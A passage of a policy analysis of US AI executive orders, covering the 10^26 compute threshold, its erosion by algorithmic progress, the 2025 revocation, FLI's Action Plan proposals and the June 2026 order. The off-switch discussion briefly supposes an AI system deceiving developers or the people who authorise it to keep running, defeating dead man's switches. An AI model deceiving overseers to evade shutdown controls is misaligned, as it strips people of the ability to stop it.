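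A rough calculation suggests this would have taken a while. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second without sparsity. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 of them would need about 58 days, or 70 million chip-hours, to perform 10^26 operations. Assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $140 million. If that price halved every two years, the same run would still cost about $2.2 million after 12 years.

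Better algorithms create the opposite problem, and probably a more urgent one. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses models that it would once have caught. According to MIRI, the computation needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months in 2024. If that pace held for the 37 months from the signing of the order to December 2026, the requirement fell by a factor of 2^(37/8), or about 25. A developer could then match a 10^26 model of October 2023 with

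10^26 ÷ 25 = 4 × 10^24 operations,

which is 4% of the threshold. A run just below 10^26 would be equivalent to about 2.5 × 10^27 operations with the methods of 2023. That is more than the 10^27 at which FLI's Safety Standards Policy (SSP) had placed a system in its strictest category.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. The 10^26 threshold, which was meant for the generation after GPT-4, would have missed most of a leading company's models three years later.

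Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was mainly discussing a different measure, how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. That measure also misses some progress, because developers then improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical results after the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

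BIS's definition of training included reinforcement learning, so BIS would have counted it towards the threshold, but not the computation a model uses after training to work through a user's question. MIRI pointed to OpenAI's o1, which became more capable by using more computation at that stage.

The rule might still have kept BIS informed about Anthropic. A single training run above 10^26 operations would have required the company to file notices for at least seven more quarters, and BIS could have used its open-ended questions to ask about smaller models. A newer company that reached the same capabilities without crossing a threshold could have gone unnoticed.

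Lowering the threshold, the obvious remedy, would strengthen Ng's objection. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks criticized a draft bill from Anthropic that set its threshold at 10^25 operations, saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The 2023 order let the Commerce Department adjust its thresholds. BIS wrote that updates might limit the number of companies affected, which implies raising the thresholds, while MIRI thought BIS might have to lower them.

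FLI's 2023 SSP partly addressed this with adjustable compute triggers and capability triggers. A Claude model with the potential for major harm would have needed approval even if Anthropic had trained it with only 10^25 operations. A small company with a harmless model would have faced no duties as long as the model stayed below the compute triggers. Capability triggers therefore address Ng's objection better than a lower threshold does.

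Capability criteria are harder to apply before training, however, because a company can calculate in advance how many operations a run will use but can only estimate what the finished model will be able to do. The SSP required approval before training, so someone would have had to predict that a run below the compute trigger would produce a dangerous model. Usually only the developer would have had enough information to make that prediction, and it would have had an incentive to predict that the model would be safe.

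In October 2024, FLI told BIS that models were becoming more capable with less computation, and argued that chips should therefore be tracked more closely. But the same trend makes a chip registry less effective, because developers can do more with clusters too small to register. FLI did not ask for a capability trigger. Its closest proposal was the one-week rule for unforeseen abilities, which would have applied only to companies that already had to report.

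## The revocation of January 2025 and FLI's position since

Trump revoked the 2023 order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. He had promised during his campaign to repeal it, and Republicans complained in their 2024 platform that it hindered AI innovation, according to Shepardson (2025), in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*.

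### Two orders in one week

Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In the list printed in the Federal Register (2025), the 2023 order comes between an order on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programs, immigration and climate policy, and did not mention AI. He also ordered a review of Biden's National Security Memoranda. The 2023 order had left military AI to a memorandum of this kind.

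Trump gave his AI-specific reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that existing policies acted as "barriers to American AI innovation" and that American AI had to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not identify a provision that had held anyone back. The reporting requirement affected few companies and could not stop any of them from training a model, so it would have been a poor example. The complaint about social agendas fits the 2023 order's civil rights provisions better.

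The second order set out how officials would undo the work done under the first:

1. Three White House advisers, responsible for science, AI and national security, would review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the 2023 order.
2. They would identify anything that conflicted with the new policy of enhancing "America's global AI dominance".
3. Agencies would suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. If that took time, they would grant every available exemption in the meantime.

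Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, subjects on which FLI had submitted comments. The three advisers had 180 days to produce an AI Action Plan.

### What ended and what survived

The reporting requirement ended immediately, as MacKenzie noted in *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order* for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It had operated for just under a year, since BIS sent out its first survey. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could try to impose a similar requirement without new legislation.

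Much of the 2023 order's other work was already complete. The law firm Mintz (2025) counted more than 60 studies, reports, guidance documents and agency councils, and therefore considered the repeal partly symbolic. Agencies could still withdraw guidance or abandon unfinished projects. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation told reporters that agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies even before the second order (Fortune, 2025). Trump left in place a separate Biden order, signed that January, that helped companies build data centers. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, suggested that he did so to help the industry grow.

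The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, also survived. The Commerce Department had set it up after the 2023 order to test advanced models and write voluntary guidelines. Revoking the order did not close the institute because the order had not created it by name, but no statute protected it. Nextgov's *What Trump 2.0 means for tech and AI regulation* (2024) warned after the election that a repeal could shut it down. Fortune (2024) reported that technology companies and think tanks were then pressing Congress to make it permanent before Trump took office. FLI published a comparison of two bills that would have done so, but Congress passed neither in time. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

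### FLI's reaction

FLI does not appear to have issued a statement on either order. Its newsletter of 31 January, *The AI 'Shadow of Evil'* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), opened with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a powerful and apparently cheap model on the day of the revocation. FLI did not mention the revocation there or in its two March issues, *Meet PERCEY* and *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan*. It did criticize the administration in *Meet PERCEY*, calling the American and British refusal to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration a missed opportunity for cooperation.

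The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) was more direct. It called the removal of the order's safeguards "irresponsible" and argued that there was no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had slowed the spread of AI.

On its page *Engaging with AI Executive Orders* (Future of Life Institute), FLI records the revocation in a parenthesis, without comment. The page opens with the statement that "both Republican and Democratic administrations have recognized the need for action on AI". An earlier version opened with the same words before FLI recorded the revocation, so they were not a response to Trump. FLI later removed a sentence that quoted the 2023 order on the "highest urgency" of governing AI safely. It also added Trump's Executive Order 14179 to its examples of government action on AI, although much of that order aimed to undo earlier action.

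The closest thing to a reaction came in November 2024, two months before the revocation, when Tegmark said that repealing the order would make little difference to safety standards because it was "quite weak regulation" (Davies, 2024, *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*). He thought it mattered more whether Trump listened to Elon Musk, who had supported a California AI safety bill, or to Republicans who opposed regulation. *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (Axios, 2024) also described Tegmark as counting on Musk to argue for tight control of AI.

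Tegmark's judgment was consistent with FLI's scorecard, on which the order had failed half the criteria. It is harder to reconcile with the five detailed recommendations on the reporting rule that FLI had sent BIS about a month earlier. FLI may have valued the rule mainly as something that later governments could build on, but in that case the repeal was a real loss.

FLI also had reasons to avoid a quarrel. In its newsletter *2024 in Review* (Future of Life Institute, 2024), FLI said it looked forward to working with the incoming administration. Musk had funded FLI's first research grants and was still one of its external advisers, and Tegmark hoped he would influence Trump. These facts make it plausible that FLI stayed silent deliberately, but they do not prove it.

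### The Action Plan proposals

FLI submitted proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan on 14 March 2025, when the White House received more than 10,000 responses to a request for ideas. Their author, Jason Van Beek, was FLI's chief government affairs officer and had spent 20 years advising John Thune, by then the Republican leader in the Senate. Van Beek (2025), in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, did not ask Trump to restore the reporting requirement. He did revive several of FLI's older requests, usually with a new argument:

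| Proposal in March 2025 | Earlier FLI request | Argument in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A moratorium on systems that could escape human control | The six-month pause | Such systems could take power from the president |
| Off-switches in all advanced systems | Shutdown mechanisms for the most powerful systems | They protect the country's chain of command |
| Renewable licenses for chips that run high-risk models | Control over access to computing power | They keep American technology from adversaries |
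| A whistleblower program | A confidential channel to BIS | It would also expose ideological bias |
| Reports of critical security incidents within 72 hours | Reports of unforeseen abilities within a week | They protect national security |
| Regular government contact with AI laboratories | Reports on training runs | It helps officials prepare for AI emergencies |

An off-switch would automatically halt a system that behaved dangerously, and only a human could restart it. The most capable systems would need a dead man's switch, which stops a machine unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Developers would have to test these switches regularly. Van Beek did not explain how an automatic switch would recognize dangerous behavior, a serious problem if a system can deceive its developers. A dead man's switch depends less on detecting such behavior, although a system could still deceive the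 people giving permission.

The chip proposal would have given the government more power than the 2023 order did. Chips in large clusters would have to renew their licenses regularly by exchanging signals with authorized servers. They would stop working if a check failed or if they detected they were outside an approved area. Van Beek wanted BIS to run the system, which would have let the agency disable an American company's cluster by withholding renewal. He presented the system as protection against foreign adversaries and did not say when BIS could refuse to renew a license.

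The licenses were part of a plan for export controls on the most dangerous models. NIST would decide which models to cover, based on their potential for cyberattacks, usefulness to terrorists and assessments from the intelligence agencies. FLI's 2024 comments to BIS had not included a capability test of this kind. Van Beek also wanted no exception for open-source models, a stricter position than FLI had taken in its advice to NIST. This was important because licensed chips offer no protection once an adversary has downloaded a model and can run it on other hardware.

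FLI also made new requests. Van Beek wanted the Labor Department to track job losses from AI in each state, and antitrust agencies to stop a few large companies from dominating the industry. Under the proposals, AI companies would get privileged access to the electricity grid only if they could show they were secure against foreign theft, and the White House would consult religious communities through its Faith Office. Van Beek also proposed an eventual ban on AI capable of superhuman persuasion, but did not ask for independent safety audits, liability for developers or government approval before a model's release, all of which FLI had sought in 2023.

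Some of the new arguments fitted the proposals badly. Van Beek based the persuasion ban partly on Trump's demand for AI without social agendas, but a highly persuasive system need not have an agenda. The whistleblower program would offer anonymity and protection from retaliation to employees who reported signs that a company was losing control of its AI. FLI extended the program to cover ideological bias, which risked burying those warnings among complaints about political slant.

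### The order of June 2026

By early 2026 FLI was openly attacking parts of Trump's AI policy. The White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, an idea the Senate had rejected by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. Trump had also tried to restrict state laws through an executive order in December 2025. In FLI's response, *Statement* (Jones, 2026), Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, called a federal override without "meaningful guardrails" a "handout to Big Tech". His wording left room for FLI to accept an override with strong federal rules.

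FLI became more hopeful after Anthropic decided in April not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview broadly because of its hacking ability. On 4 May The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release. FLI found the idea "enormously encouraging" and asked for a review process "with real teeth", according to Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*.

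Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the event, telling reporters he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, PBS reported. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, without ceremony on 2 June. The revision cut the government's time to examine a model from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

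The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
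3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as organizations that would use it to strengthen their security. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

Developers can decline to take part. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", which is close to what FLI had wanted since 2023. Both the May draft and the final order ruled out that approach.

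Most of the remaining provisions concern cyber defense. One creates a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate on finding and fixing software flaws. The order does not create a working group, although FLI said in its response of 3 June that it did. FLI probably got this description from the press reports in May.

In that response, *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), Aguirre called the order "an important step in the right direction". He added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" and asked for mandatory government review of the most powerful systems before release, with the power to block any that posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

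| | 2023 order | June 2026 order | FLI's request in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which models? | Mainly those above 10^26 operations | Those with advanced cyber capabilities | The most powerful |
| What does the government get? | Plans and test results | Access to the model | A review before release |
| Can it block a release? | No | No | Yes |

The June order made one improvement on the 2023 order that FLI had long wanted. Government experts could test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's results, even if the model was trained with relatively little computing power. But the tests covered only cyber capabilities, whereas the 2023 order also covered biological weapons and self-replication. More importantly, a company that feared a bad result could keep its model out of the process.

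Aguirre's request would have closed that gap, but it was milder than FLI's Safety Standards Policy of 2023. He asked for review before release but not before training, and his wording seemed to require the government to find an unacceptable risk rather than require the developer to show that the system was safe. A review before release would come too late if a model caused harm during training or testing.

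### Later statements

FLI still wanted stronger measures. By the time of its newsletter of 1 November 2025, more than 65,000 people had signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. On 8 June 2026, five days after its response to Trump's order, FLI warned of "a runaway to superintelligence" when Anthropic drew attention to the risks of AI that improves itself. In late September, a group of heads of state called for control of frontier AI models. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, responded by urging pressure on companies to immediately limit the use of AI to build better AI.

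In the autumn, FLI also announced a hub for AI litigation and filed a brief in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, according to its newsletter index. On 5 November, Kleinman responded to the Senate midterm results with a statement titled *The pro-human movement is winning*. FLI does not appear to have issued another statement on the June order or withdrawn its demand for mandatory review by early December.
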